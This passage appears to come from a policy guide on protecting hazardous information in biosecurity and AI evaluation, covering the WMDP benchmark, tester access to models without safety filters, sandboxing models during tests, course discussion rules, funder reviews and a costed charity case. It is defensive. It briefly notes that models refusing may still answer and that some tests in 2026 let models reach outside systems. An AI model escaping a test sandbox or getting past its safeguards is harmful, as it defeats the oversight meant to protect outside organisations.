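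*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Researchers use it to measure hazardous knowledge in AI models and to test methods of removing that knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues wanted anyone to be able to use the benchmark, so the questions had to be safe to publish. They cover topics close to the most dangerous knowledge, such as earlier steps or separate components.

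Li and colleagues filtered the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* in three stages. The team immediately excluded any question that experts flagged as sensitive. Two more experts then checked every biology and chemistry question. Finally, lawyers helped the team check that publication would comply with US export controls, which can apply to technical information as well as goods. The first version had 4,157 questions, and the conference version had 3,668.

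The WMDP team left 122 sensitive biology questions out of the public test and kept them as a private one. Two models scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after the team tried to remove hazardous knowledge. For the larger model, that attempt cut the score on the public biology questions from 76.3 to 30.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing. The similar scores on the two sets suggest that a tester can leave out the most dangerous questions and still measure much the same thing. But both models are far weaker than current ones, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that WMDP questions often resemble a science quiz more than real tasks. In a test of practical skill, leaving out the dangerous questions might remove more of the useful information.

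Filtering also creates an attention hazard, because a thief who steals the file of rejected questions learns which ones the experts consider most dangerous. A tester should delete the rejected questions or, if it needs them as a private test, move them to isolated storage that very few people can access.

**Results.** An overall score reveals little that would help someone do harm. A detailed breakdown could show which model gives the best help with a particular technique, and a transcript may contain the help itself. SecureBio reports results as summary statistics, mainly so that developers cannot train a model to do well on specific tasks. It withholds hazardous material, which it identifies using expert advice and a reference set called BioTIER, and states whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information but have no authority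 to hide poor results.

Experiments with people also produce sensitive documents. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other could also use a version of Anthropic's model Claude without safeguards. Each plan is hazardous, whatever its score. Before such a trial begins, the tester needs to decide where people will write, who will mark the plans and when to destroy them.

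**Access without safeguards.** A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to answer it, so a tester who sees only refusals cannot tell what a user could get by bypassing the safeguards. SecureBio therefore requests versions without safety filters or safety training. Someone who stole the tester's login could use such a model much as if they had stolen its weights, until the developer closed the account.

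The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, separates tests of what a model can do (capability tests) from tests of whether its safeguards work. A tester who only checks the safeguards can often use the ordinary protected version of the model. For capability tests, the developer can host the model and let the tester send requests, so the weights never leave the developer's control. Accounts should belong to named people, require a passkey and expire when the test ends. If the risk of a stolen login is the same each week, an account open for two weeks carries one twenty-sixth of the risk of one open all year.

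### What developers and testers require of each other

Developers typically limit outside testers' access, technical information and time. These limits reduce the chance of a leak but can make a test less reliable. The EU code for general-purpose AI calls for qualified outside testers to have suitable information security and to agree to protect any confidential business information they need. A developer can turn this into contract terms that set who may use the model and from which devices, how long the tester may keep transcripts, and how soon it must report a suspected breach. The tester also needs to keep staff from discussing unreleased models outside the project, because know-how can also leak through conversation.

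Testers have to protect their questions from developers as well. If a developer trains a model on the questions, a high score may show only that the model has memorised the answers. SecureBio forbids firms to train on any part of its tests and does not give them the solutions to its private tests. It also keeps a "holdout" set of questions that it shares with no one, and compares each model's scores on the shared and holdout questions. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 200 shared questions correctly but only 60 per cent of 50 equally difficult holdout questions. Chance would seldom produce so large a gap, so the shared questions have probably leaked into the model's training data.

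SecureBio also adds canary strings, which are unique runs of characters, to its tests. If a string turns up on a public website, the test has leaked. A canary string won't reveal a leak if the person who obtained the file keeps it private, and a thief can delete the string. Running a test on a hosted model sends the questions, including any from the holdout set, through the developer's computers. The tester and developer therefore need to agree in advance which requests the developer will log, who can read the logs and when the developer will delete them.

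A tester also has to contain the model during the test. In 2026, misconfigured tests of AI models reached the systems of outside organisations. A model that can run programs should therefore work in an isolated system with no internet access, and someone who did not build that system should try to break out of it before the test starts. SecureBio reserves the right to change or refuse a test if the protections against harmful use are inadequate. A small tester may find such a right hard to use when a developer is paying and the release date is close, so the contract should state that the tester will be paid for its work even if it refuses to run the test.

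## Community groups, course providers and funders

Course organisers often don't know who will join next month's discussion because their courses are open to newcomers, whereas a tester of AI models can name everyone who has an account on its systems. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI and biosecurity, has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022. In April 2026 it also helped organise a biosecurity hackathon, a weekend contest to build useful software, and told applicants they needed no experience in the field. Kamil, who runs operations at BlueDot's partner Apart Research, reports more than 55 hackathons and 7,000 participants at Apart.

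### Why laboratory controls fit badly

Most laboratory controls protect objects in a known place from a known group of people. A community organisation's main work is conversation, and everyone who takes part leaves with what they heard. There is no freezer to put behind three barriers and there are no vials to count. Volunteers may help for six weeks and then leave, so any list of trusted people soon goes out of date.

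Vetting everyone would take a lot of staff time. If an identity check, two references and a call took two hours per person, a course with 800 applicants a year would spend 1,600 hours on them, nearly a full-time job. The checks would also put off students, people changing careers and applicants from countries where references are hard to get, who are the people such a course exists to reach. And they would catch very few attackers, since attackers are rare and many have clean records. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even small, trusted groups from inventing attacks, partly because trustworthiness is so hard to judge. They mention Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the suspect in the anthrax case, both of whom had passed official checks.

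Laboratory managers can stop an experiment and discipline anyone who ignores them, but a course organiser can't stop a former participant from publishing a blog post. Organisers do better to restrict the material they present than to restrict attendance. Anything said in an open session may become public, so these sessions should not include hazardous material.

A few laboratory habits are still useful. Someone should be responsible for security, the list of who can open which files should be accurate, and people should be able to report mistakes without fear of punishment.

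### What these organisations hold

Course applications contain names, employers, career histories and often frank accounts of why someone wants to change jobs. Conference organisers also collect health needs, hotel bookings and passport details for visa letters. A leak of these records could seriously harm an applicant whose employer doesn't know about the application, or whose government punishes contact with foreign groups.

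Grant files contain unpublished plans, salaries and candid opinions about people who will never see them. Notes of closed meetings can be just as sensitive, because people speak more freely when they expect privacy. An organisation known for careful judgement also receives other people's drafts, sometimes because the sender suspects the draft is dangerous and wants advice.

The trust that contacts place in the organisation may be more useful to an attacker than any of its files, so the baseline controls, especially passkeys, matter as much here as at an organisation with secrets of its own.

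### Collecting less

An organisation has less to protect if it collects less information. Before each application round, the organiser can check who will use each answer on the form. A selector may need to know an applicant's field but not their date of birth. Only people who need a visa letter should send passport details, and only after the organisation has offered them a place.

The website should ask people not to send hazardous details and should list a contact for anyone who is unsure. If a dangerous draft arrives anyway, the recipient should not forward it to colleagues for their opinion, because someone would then have to find and delete every copy.

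Hackathons need a similar rule for the work they produce. A team that builds a tool to screen DNA orders may discover what existing tools miss. If the organisers publish every entry automatically, they may publish that weakness too. Organisers can instead have teams submit privately, ask a qualified reviewer to read the entries that test defences, and publish the rest at once. Few entries will need the formal publication review that Atanda and colleagues describe.

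### Rules for discussion

The course guidance that Bakerlee and Alexanian wrote, in the May 2024 version for a BlueDot Impact course, makes six recommendations:

1. Don't brainstorm new ways to cause harm with biology.
2. Use well-known historical examples when discussing threats.
3. Concentrate on defences that work against many threats and have few drawbacks.
4. Consult others before acting, for example before publishing a blog post or launching a hackathon.
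5. Step in kindly if a discussion becomes hazardous.
6. Use the available resources, and ask for help.

One reason for the first rule is that talking about a threat can give people the idea. Bakerlee and Alexanian cite a 1999 email in which al-Qaeda's deputy leader wrote that the group had noticed biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how simple they were to make. Another reason is that most professionals in pandemic preparedness don't focus on the most extreme catastrophes, so if hundreds of discussion groups focus on them, well-meaning beginners could produce most of the world's new ideas for causing one.

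The guidance also lists topics that its authors, after checking with experienced colleagues, consider generally safe. Newcomers can use the list instead of guessing which topics are safe, though several come with a limit.

| Generally safe to discuss | Leave out |
|---|---|
| An imaginary respiratory virus that spreads like measles and kills 99 per cent of the people it infects | The biology that could produce it |
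| Famous outbreaks and past state weapons programmes | Obscure details that few people have noticed, even if they are public |
| How much current chatbots help with long-known biological weapons, and published ways to measure this | Anything about AI's ability to think of new weapons |

The group treats the imaginary virus as a "black box", agreeing on what it does without asking how. Participants can then discuss how quickly a city would notice it or which workers would need masks first.

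Bakerlee and Alexanian describe four ways to respond when a discussion becomes hazardous. Someone can interrupt and say they are uncomfortable, which is easier if the group agreed at its first meeting that anyone may do so. Someone can reframe the question around a historical case or treat the dangerous detail as a black box. If a participant starts to speculate about how to make a virus spread faster, the facilitator might say, "Let's assume it already spreads that fast. What should hospitals do?" Someone can change the subject without explanation, which is better when an open objection would tell everyone that the idea is dangerous. Or they can do nothing at the time and talk to the participant or the organiser afterwards.

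These methods suit a conversation that has simply drifted into dangerous subjects. Bakerlee and Alexanian admit they have little general advice for people who have considered the risks and sincerely disagree about them. They want participants to speak up or contact the organisers if a group keeps returning to dangerous subjects.

The guidance is unofficial, and its authors expect some experienced colleagues to disagree with parts of it. It is based on argument and experience, because nobody can count the attacks that less open discussion prevented. But the rules hardly limit what a reading group can learn, since a beginner seldom needs the details of a new weapon to study vaccines, air filters or treaties.

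An AI safety course can adapt the rules. Its participants might avoid sharing working methods for getting past a model's safeguards, or confidential research from their employers.

### Why people should consult before they share

Someone who follows all the discussion rules may still have a hazardous idea at home and wonder whether to publish it. The more people who have the same idea, the greater the danger that one of them will publish it, even if they are all careful and well-meaning. If each person acts on their own judgement, the one most optimistic about publishing decides for everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) called this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

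Suppose that publishing an idea would do more harm than good, and that each person who has the idea wrongly decides to publish it with probability p. If N people decide independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With p at 5 per cent, the chance rises quickly:

| People who have the idea | Chance that at least one publishes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
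| 25 | 72% |
| 60 | 95% |

Although each of the 25 people is right 95 per cent of the time, the group will probably release the idea, even if nobody is selfish or unusually reckless. Bakerlee and Alexanian note that 24 people can keep an idea to themselves and the 25th can still release it permanently.

Bostrom and colleagues derive the same effect from errors of judgement. In their model, each person estimates the value of an action, and the estimates scatter around the true value. If the action's harm equals the typical error (one standard deviation), each person has about a 16 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about half. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated what the item was worth.

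In one of Bostrom and colleagues' historical cases, probably only four governments knew how the hydrogen bomb worked until the late 1970s, and each had kept it secret. Staff at an American magazine, *The Progressive*, then worked out the mechanism and published it because they believed that secrecy kept the public out of nuclear policy. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether this was a mistake. They are surer that Thomas Austin, a landowner, made a mistake when he released a few imported rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many people could have done so before him, and the rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

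"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" offers three remedies. The first is for people to share their information and reasoning, which is often impossible when the information is itself the hazard. The second is for each person to be more cautious when more people are in the same position. In one version of the model, each of two people should act only if the estimated benefit is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and each of four people only if it is at least as large as the typical error. Few people can do that calculation for a real decision. The third is to leave the decision to a group, an institution or one chosen person while remaining free to disagree, which the paper summarises as "comply in action, defy in thought".

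A company can impose the third remedy through its managers, while a loose community has to rely on habit. Suppose all 25 people ask the same adviser before publishing and follow the advice. The adviser, like each of them, makes a mistake 5 per cent of the time, but independently of them. The idea gets out only if at least one person wants to publish it and the adviser wrongly agrees, so the chance falls from 72 per cent to about 4 per cent. If the adviser thinks so much like the others that they approve half of the mistakes, the chance falls only to 36 per cent, so the adviser should come from outside the immediate group.

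Each organisation should name an adviser and a deputy, and publish how to reach them. The first message to them should describe the decision without the hazardous details. One overly cautious adviser can block a useful project as easily as one person can release a dangerous idea, so an adviser who says no should give a reason where possible, and the person asking should be able to get a second opinion.

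The main objection is that people who act alone have often been right. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, cites Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands. It also argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, and that a general rule against acting alone would add to it. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour their principle. If Daniel Ellsberg had followed it, he might not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. They reply that people may remember the successes of lone action better than its failures, and that a fair vote on Ellsberg's leak might have included the public as well as officials with access to the papers.

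The objection is strong against a rule that covers every kind of action. It is much weaker against asking for advice before releasing a hazardous biological idea, because nobody can take the idea back and waiting two days for an answer usually does little harm. One reader of the essay suggests a good compromise, "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." People should form their own opinions and consult only before taking an important step. An organisation should also clearly exempt reports of misconduct or unsafe work. Nobody should need permission from colleagues to report them to a regulator or the police.

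### Files, deletion dates and events

An organisation that handles few hazardous ideas still has to protect its records. Most staff and volunteers need only a small part of them. A facilitator who leads a group of 12 needs those 12 names, and access to them should end with the course. If every facilitator can open all 800 applications, one infected laptop can expose every applicant.

Passport details, grant assessments and notes of closed meetings should go in separate folders that only two or three people can open. Before a closed meeting, the organiser should decide whether anyone needs to take notes. A list of decisions without names is often enough. The organiser should also turn off automatic transcription, because it creates a complete record and may store it with another company.

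An organisation needs to set a deletion date for each kind of record when it first collects it, because otherwise nobody will have a reason to delete it later. It can delete visa documents after the trip, and unsuccessful applications a few months after the decision. The dates should also cover backups and downloaded copies, and allow for any records that the law or a grant agreement requires the organisation to keep.

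Event checks should deal with impersonation and careless sharing without turning the event into a secure site. Staff can confirm a speaker's identity through contact details they find independently. If a talk will cover threats, staff can read the slides beforehand and agree whether anyone may record it. Participants can wear badges in person and receive individual links for online sessions. A public attendee list should include only people who have agreed to appear on it.

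### The dispute over secrecy

Some people in the field think it is already too cautious. Crawford and colleagues complain that calling something an "info hazard" can end a discussion even when the information is public, and that the person objecting may refuse to give reasons because they might be hazardous too. Nobody else can then check whether the objection was sensible.

This secrecy can make a community's reasoning worse. If ten people reach the same conclusion about a threat after studying it independently, their agreement is good evidence, but if they all defer to one senior colleague, it reflects only that colleague's opinion. People who can't discuss how a catastrophe might happen also struggle to judge whether biological risks deserve more money than risks from nuclear weapons or AI. Policymakers may distrust advisers who want funding for a defence but won't fully explain the danger.

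Secrecy harms newcomers the most. They can't learn where the limits are by watching experienced people discuss difficult cases, and they can't show employers work they aren't allowed to publish. Some conclude that a field with so little public discussion has nothing to offer them. Authority then becomes concentrated among the few people who know the secrets. If those people also work for the main funders, junior researchers who disagree with them may risk losing their salaries.

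Secrecy can also delay the development of defences. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently couldn't neutralise. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. Lewis, Millett and colleagues point out in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018) that this severely limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Earlier sharing might have settled the matter sooner. The case is a less useful guide to pandemic threats, because Lewis and colleagues thought the worst plausible result was a new terror weapon rather than a global catastrophe.

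Too much caution may increase the danger. Crawford and colleagues warn that people who find a forum's rules unreasonable can start another with no rules.

Bakerlee and Alexanian accept much of this and call the effect on people's reasoning "awful". They defend their rules as a default for beginners and allow that someone able to build a defence may need to know more. In their experience, historical weapons programmes and published research were enough for choosing priorities, without details of imagined future weapons. They also doubt the argument that silence is pointless because someone else will eventually share the idea. An apparently obvious idea can take a long time to occur to a second person, as Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace.

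Gregory Lewis, who led the 2018 paper, offered a different reply in the comments on the post by Crawford and colleagues. He wrote that the main reason for discretion is often political sensitivity rather than information hazards. Biosecurity involves powerful institutions, and a clumsy newcomer can discredit a good proposal or alienate the people who would have to carry it out. He may well be right, but then people should give that reason. Telling newcomers that a topic is politically sensitive reveals nothing about a weapon, and it gives them an explanation they can learn from and argue with.

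Much of the disagreement disappears when the two sides consider a specific question. For example, a group might ask whether to stockpile $500 respirators for 80 million essential workers, at a cost of $40 billion. It could assume that there is a 1 per cent chance, over the life of the equipment, of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people, and that the respirators would prevent a tenth of those deaths. The stockpile would then save 100,000 lives on average, at $400,000 each. The group can debate the price, the storage and the number of workers without discussing the virus.

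The 1 per cent probability is harder to debate because the evidence for it is sensitive. If the true figure is 0.01 per cent, each life saved costs $40 million, so a sceptic may reasonably refuse to accept the higher figure on trust. A few people with different views and no stake in the answer could examine the evidence privately and publish a range for the probability and how much they disagreed. Everyone else could then use the range without knowing the details.

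Reformers have proposed a manual with worked examples, a hotline for quick questions, and a private, moderated forum. The manual is the easiest to provide, and the 2024 guidance is a start, although it barely covers blog posts, shared documents or questions to chatbots. At the National Academies workshop, James Diggans called for more formal norms on which information hazards are significant, after experience with reviewers who disagreed. A hotline would help with cases that no manual covers, provided its staff answer quickly and publish general lessons. The forum is the riskiest proposal, because it would collect hazardous discussions in one place and bring back the problem of deciding whom to admit. It would work best for subjects that are sensitive but not dangerous, such as political strategy or failed projects.

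Lewis and colleagues suggest looking for options between complete openness and complete secrecy, and recommend sharing hazardous information in whatever way gives defenders the greatest advantage over attackers. A community that follows this approach can be strict about a few technical details and open about nearly everything else.

### What funders should require and pay for

Funders have more authority than a discussion group, because they can refuse to pay. In January 2026 NTI published *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity & Biosafety Risks* for funders of life science research. It supports the International Bio Funders' Compact, whose members have committed to taking these risks into account. The guidance is voluntary, and not every member necessarily endorses it. For privately funded research, the funder's own review may be the only one.

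The review has three steps and applies only to proposals that the funder has already shortlisted for their scientific value.

1. **Rapid screening.** The funder asks whether the project involves a pathogen that could cause an epidemic or pandemic, a change that could make a biological agent cause large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential for such harm is unknown. If all three answers are no, the proposal returns to the normal process.
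2. **Detailed assessment.** The funder considers how much harm could follow and how likely it is. It looks at the planned procedures, the facility, the safety staff and the institution's record, then asks whether safer research could bring the same benefits.
3. **Risk reduction.** The funder checks the applicant's safety and security arrangements and decides what must improve before work begins.

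NTI's *Risky Business*, a plain summary of the guidance, estimates that the first step takes minutes. High-risk research should go ahead only if it meets four requirements. The researchers must show that they will work safely, securely and responsibly, and that they have minimised the remaining risk. They must give adequate assurance that the research will bring substantial public health benefits in the near term, with a plausible plan for sharing them fairly around the world. They must also show that no safer research could achieve the same goals.

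In the third step, NTI wants funders to look for three plans. A biosecurity plan covers matters such as staff, materials, information and physical access. A pre-publication plan identifies sensitive results and explains who must approve their release. The third plan commits researchers to pause and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous. This plan is useful only if the funder has someone who can respond.

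Like NTI's framework for biological tools, the guidance has no scores or cut-offs. NTI says funders don't need to be biosecurity experts to use the guidance. That seems right for the rapid screening, but few generalists could predict whether an experiment will make a virus spread more easily, so a small foundation should pay an independent specialist for the second step. The foundation will also need other advice on purely computational research and AI-enabled design of biological products, which the guidance doesn't yet cover.

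**Making security a condition of the grant.** The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) has a biosecurity policy for the outside organisations it works with, and provides forms to help them show that they comply, including a self-assessment and a flow chart for identifying biological risks in a project. Standard forms save small grantees from guessing what the funder wants, but they are weaker evidence than an inspection because the grantee fills them in.

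Grant conditions should suit the grantee. A pathogen laboratory may need all three of NTI's plans, but a student group needs only the baseline controls, discussion rules and someone to consult. A funder might require the group to turn on multi-factor login for every account before the first payment, and to promptly report any breach that exposes other people's data.

If a funder requires security measures but doesn't pay for them, a small grantee may have to take the money from its programme. NTI tells funders to check whether the institution or the proposal provides staff and money for security. If neither does, the funder should consider offering support before approval or declining the proposal. A £5,000 budget line for security adds 5 per cent to a £100,000 grant and lets the funder see whether the grantee spends the money as intended.

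Finding someone to do security work can be harder than paying for it. In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser reported that Open Philanthropy had been looking for a full-time security specialist to help its grantees since February 2018 without success. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures elsewhere, and the job was unusual. Smaller funders can pay for a few days of outside advice. They can let the grantee choose from several firms, so that it isn't pressured to accept the funder's choice. The firm should report weaknesses only to the grantee and tell the funder when it has finished.

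Funders also need to protect what they learn from their own reviews. If a foundation stores the security plans of 30 laboratories, anyone who steals those files could use them to break into any of the laboratories. The foundation's staff can read each plan on the laboratory's own system and record only their decision. Application forms should ask for only a general description of any hazard.

### A worked case

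An invented British charity has 12 staff. Each year it receives 800 applications for an online biosecurity course and accepts 300 people, who meet in 25 groups of 12 with volunteer facilitators. It also holds a two-day conference with 30 speakers and 200 participants, 40 of whom need visa letters.

The charity rates its assets using the three FIPS 199 grades.

| Asset | If leaked | If altered | If lost | Main control |
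|---|---|---|---|---|
| Website and reading list | Not applicable | Moderate | Low | Only two people can edit them |
| Course applications | Moderate | Low | Low | Short form, fixed deletion dates |
| Passport details for 40 people | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Restricted folder, deletion after travel |
| Conference list with employers and hotels | Moderate | Low | Moderate | No public list without consent |
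| Notes of one closed meeting | Moderate | Low | Low | Decisions only, without names |
| Staff email accounts | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Passkeys, calls to confirm unusual requests |
| Unrequested draft about a gap in a country's defences | High | Low | Low | Delete it and tell the sender |

The charity deletes the draft. It also learns that one participant could go to prison if her government found out she had attended, so a leak of her record would rate high too. The charity agrees with her to keep her name off the shared list, deals with her by phone and doesn't store her travel plans. Nothing left on its systems rates above moderate.

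It therefore plans for OC2, an individual professional hacker or an opportunistic attack by a stronger group. It adopts the 56 measures in IG1. It also gets Cyber Essentials Plus certification because an intruder could use its accounts to reach many other organisations. The £440 basic certification fee in the next table is real. The other prices, which are before tax, and all the hours are invented estimates.

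| Control | Hours, first year | Hours, later years | Cash, first year | Cash, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline controls and the rest of IG1 | 60 | 25 | £1,200 | £600 |
| Shorter forms and deletion dates | 16 | 6 | £0 | £0 |
| Restricted folders and access reviews | 12 | 8 | £0 | £0 |
| Discussion rules and facilitator training | 16 | 8 | £0 | £0 |
| Named person to consult, with an outside adviser | 10 | 10 | £1,000 | £1,000 |
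| Checks on speakers and at the door | 26 | 26 | £300 | £300 |
| Cyber Essentials and Plus | 20 | 12 | £2,040 | £2,040 |
| **Total** | **160** | **95** | **£4,540** | **£3,940** |

If an hour of staff time costs £30, the programme costs £9,340 in the first year and £6,790 in each later year. The first year's work takes less than 1 per cent of the staff's time and a tenth of the 1,600 hours that vetting every applicant would take. If a serious breach would cost the charity and everyone else £200,000, the programme is worth its cost in later years as long as it cuts the yearly chance of a breach by at least 3.4 percentage points.

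Setting and applying the deletion dates takes 16 hours' work and greatly reduces the number of applications the charity holds. Without them, it would have 4,000 after five years. If it deletes unsuccessful applications after six months and the others after a year, it will have about 550 at any time. A thief would then get far fewer people's details, and most would be recent enough for the charity to warn the people affected.

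A criminal group that spent months attacking the charity, or a state that spent a few days, might still get in. The charity accepts this risk because it no longer holds anything that would directly help someone cause mass harm. It tells participants that it will never ask for passwords or confidential work by email, so impostors are less likely to succeed.

The decision would change if a government asked the charity to host a closed workshop on unfixed weaknesses in the government's defences against epidemics. The notes would rate high because a leak could lead to mass harm, and a capable state might want them. To keep them, the charity would need a separate system that meets much stricter standards, which could easily cost tens of thousands of pounds. It would do better to help choose the participants and let a government body with a suitable system host the meeting and keep the notes. If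 the charity insisted on keeping them itself, it should have the stricter system working before sending any invitations.

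## Checking that the protection works and when to change it

A security plan starts to go out of date as soon as an organisation adopts it. A volunteer can leave and still have access to a folder, a backup can stop running, or a new supplier can receive a copy of the participant list. An attacker may notice these failures before anyone else does, so someone has to look for them deliberately.

### Regular checks

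An organisation without security staff can do all of these checks itself except the outside test. The intervals are a matter of judgement, and an organisation whose volunteers change often should shorten them.

| Check | What to do | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Compare the people who can open each restricted folder with the people who need it | Every three months, and after each course or event |
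| Leavers | Look for open accounts, working shared links and unreturned keys | Monthly |
| Backup | Restore a file, a folder and a whole mailbox to a spare computer, then open them | Every six months |
| Incident rehearsal | Talk through an invented incident for two hours | Yearly |
| Suppliers | List who holds the organisation's data, close unused accounts and read any new audit report | Yearly, and before signing a contract |
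| Outside test | Pay a specialist to try to get in | Every year or two if others depend on the organisation, and after a major change of systems |

Checking every leaver's access is worthwhile. If three of 30 leavers can still log in, a random check of five has a 57 per cent chance of missing all three.

A backup passes a test only if the restored files open and the organisation could have managed without them during the restoration. If a charity loses its participant list two days before a conference, a backup that takes five days to restore would be too late.

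For a rehearsal, the director might describe a morning when 200 participants receive a message from her account asking for their passport details. Staff then work out who can lock the account, how to reach everyone without email, and who will tell the people affected. They should finish with a short list of problems to fix, each with a person responsible and a deadline.

An outside test shows, at most, that an organisation can withstand as much effort as the testers put in. RAND assumes that an OC2 attacker has several weeks, so a specialist's failure to get in after two days does not show that the organisation could withstand such an attacker. A laboratory or AI developer that plans for stronger attackers needs longer tests that include physical entry and the misuse of an employee's access.

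British organisations can also sign up for the NCSC's free Early Warning service, which alerts them to signs of an attack. It notified 8,500 organisations of suspected break-ins in its latest reporting year, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

### Signs of too little protection, and of too much

A manager can learn a lot by choosing one sensitive file and asking where all the copies are. If nobody knows, the organisation can't protect the file or delete it. Shared accounts are another bad sign, because the logs can't show who did what and people who leave still know the password.

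A year without any reported mistakes should also worry a manager. People send emails to the wrong address and lose phones, so an absence of reports often means that staff don't recognise incidents or are afraid to mention them. Chatham House's *Documenting and reporting laboratory safety and security breaches* warns that senior managers can create a culture of fear that stops laboratory workers from reporting.

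There are also signs of too much protection. If staff mark 900 of 1,000 files as sensitive, the label no longer helps anyone find the 20 that could do serious harm. If they discuss work in private chat groups because the approved system is too slow, the organisation's access controls and deletion dates don't apply to those conversations. If nobody can say what a rule protects, the organisation should find out or drop the rule.

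There is some evidence that burdensome security rules lead to workarounds. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), reports that FedRAMP, the US government programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, approved new services so slowly that some agencies used unapproved ones. The study also warns that excessive burdens can cause "compliance fatigue" and superficial work. One expert told the researchers that organisations under rigid rules may complete the checklist and assume they are secure.

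But strictness may not be the main problem. The FedRAMP workaround came from delay, and a security manager told the same researchers that the precise rules for classified work were easier to understand and follow. This evidence comes from case studies and interviews, so it does not show how common workarounds are. A manager who finds staff using a private channel should first ask what the approved one lacks, since a fix such as a quicker login may bring them back without any change to the rule.

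### Reporting mistakes without fear

A "just culture" is a compromise between punishing every mistake, which means an organisation will hear about few of them, and excusing everything, which leaves it unable to deal with recklessness. In health care, *Adverse event reporting and patient safety* distinguishes human error, which calls for a better system, from at-risk behaviour, which calls for coaching, and from reckless behaviour, which may call for discipline.

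A course organiser who sends a participant list to the wrong person because the email program filled in the address has made an error. A colleague who regularly emails the list to avoid a slow shared folder is taking a risk, and one who posts it publicly after two warnings is reckless. The organisation should base its response on the behaviour, even if nobody saw the public post.

The middle category, at-risk behaviour, is the hardest to judge. In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, people who assessed filmed scenes differed in their opinions of it. Managers can decide more consistently by asking the same questions each time, such as whether the person could have foreseen the risk and whether a safer option was practical.

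Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, proposed a just culture for US oversight of high-risk biology. It has four parts:

1. **Graduated enforcement.** Regulators would begin by helping an institution find the cause of a problem. They would move towards fines if it refused, delayed or kept failing, and would punish deliberate or reckless behaviour at once.
2. **Non-punitive reporting.** A national system would collect accidents, security incidents and near misses, and people could report anonymously if someone could still verify the report. Reporting would not protect anyone from the consequences of negligence or misconduct, and the system would need safeguards against false accusations.
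3. **Technical assistance.** Researchers could ask the government for advice and would have legal protection if they followed it. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity once had this role, but the government consulted it on only a handful of projects, all of them already finished, and removed the role from its charter in 2012.
4. **Outreach.** Officials would visit laboratories, attend conferences and publish information about incidents. The University of Texas Medical Branch has kept a public database of possible exposures in its laboratories since 2002.

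The main precedent for a just culture is aviation, where the US regulator adopted the idea in 2015. Snyder and colleagues note that accident rates have fallen almost every year for the past decade. They also point to Canada, which has legally enforceable rules but usually tries cooperation first, and which still does well in research. Neither example proves that a just culture caused these results. Better aircraft and training may also have reduced accidents.

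Security also differs from safety because a thief will not report the theft. Non-punitive reporting can reveal miscounted samples in a freezer, a wrongly shared file or a colleague in trouble, but a laboratory still needs inventories and logs to detect deliberate misuse. Penalties can also discourage reporting. For example, the threat of losing federal funding under the US policy of July 2026 gives an institution a reason not to report a borderline case.

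Two papers make related proposals for national bodies. The Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center's *An Independent Bioresponsibility Agency for Safe and Secure Life Sciences Research* proposes combining non-punitive reporting with an independent federal regulator. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* recommends a central register of incidents and near misses involving AI and biology. A small charity needs only to promise that it won't discipline anyone for an honest mistake they report promptly, and to routinely tell staff what changed as a result of reports.

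### Lessons from other regulated industries

Mitch and colleagues studied how American regulators and industry bodies get private organisations to protect dangerous or sensitive things. They found that a successful regime needs four elements:

- leadership with enough legal power, money and expertise;
- clear security requirements;
- a way to verify that organisations meet them;
- a way to enforce them.

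Weakness in any of the four tends to leave more gaps in security.

| Regime | What it protects | What happened in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear regulation | Power plants | The regulator concentrates inspections on operators with repeated or serious problems, and can revoke a licence |
| CFATS | High-risk chemical sites | Officials did not update the cybersecurity guidance for more than ten years, and the regime's legal authority expired in 2023 |
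| HIPAA | Health records | The number of investigators fell by 30 per cent between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose |
| NERC | The electricity grid | Some companies did not fully follow voluntary standards, so Congress made them enforceable |
| PCI DSS | Payment card data | Some scanning tools missed known flaws, so organisations with serious weaknesses got certificates |
| DFARS | Sensitive defence information | Contractors vouched for their own security, but a 2019 audit found that some lacked basic controls |
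| NISP | Classified information held by contractors | The rules are precise, but their cost deters small firms |
| FedRAMP | Government data in cloud services | Delays led some agencies to use unapproved services |

The strongest evidence is that self-assessment is unreliable. US health officials relied on it in the early years of HIPAA, and when they began to audit a sample of organisations, they found widespread failures. The defence department had the same experience and now requires outside assessments for many contractors. Audits are expensive, so regulators often use incident reports and automatic scans to decide whom to inspect. They usually give an organisation a chance to correct a problem before penalising it.

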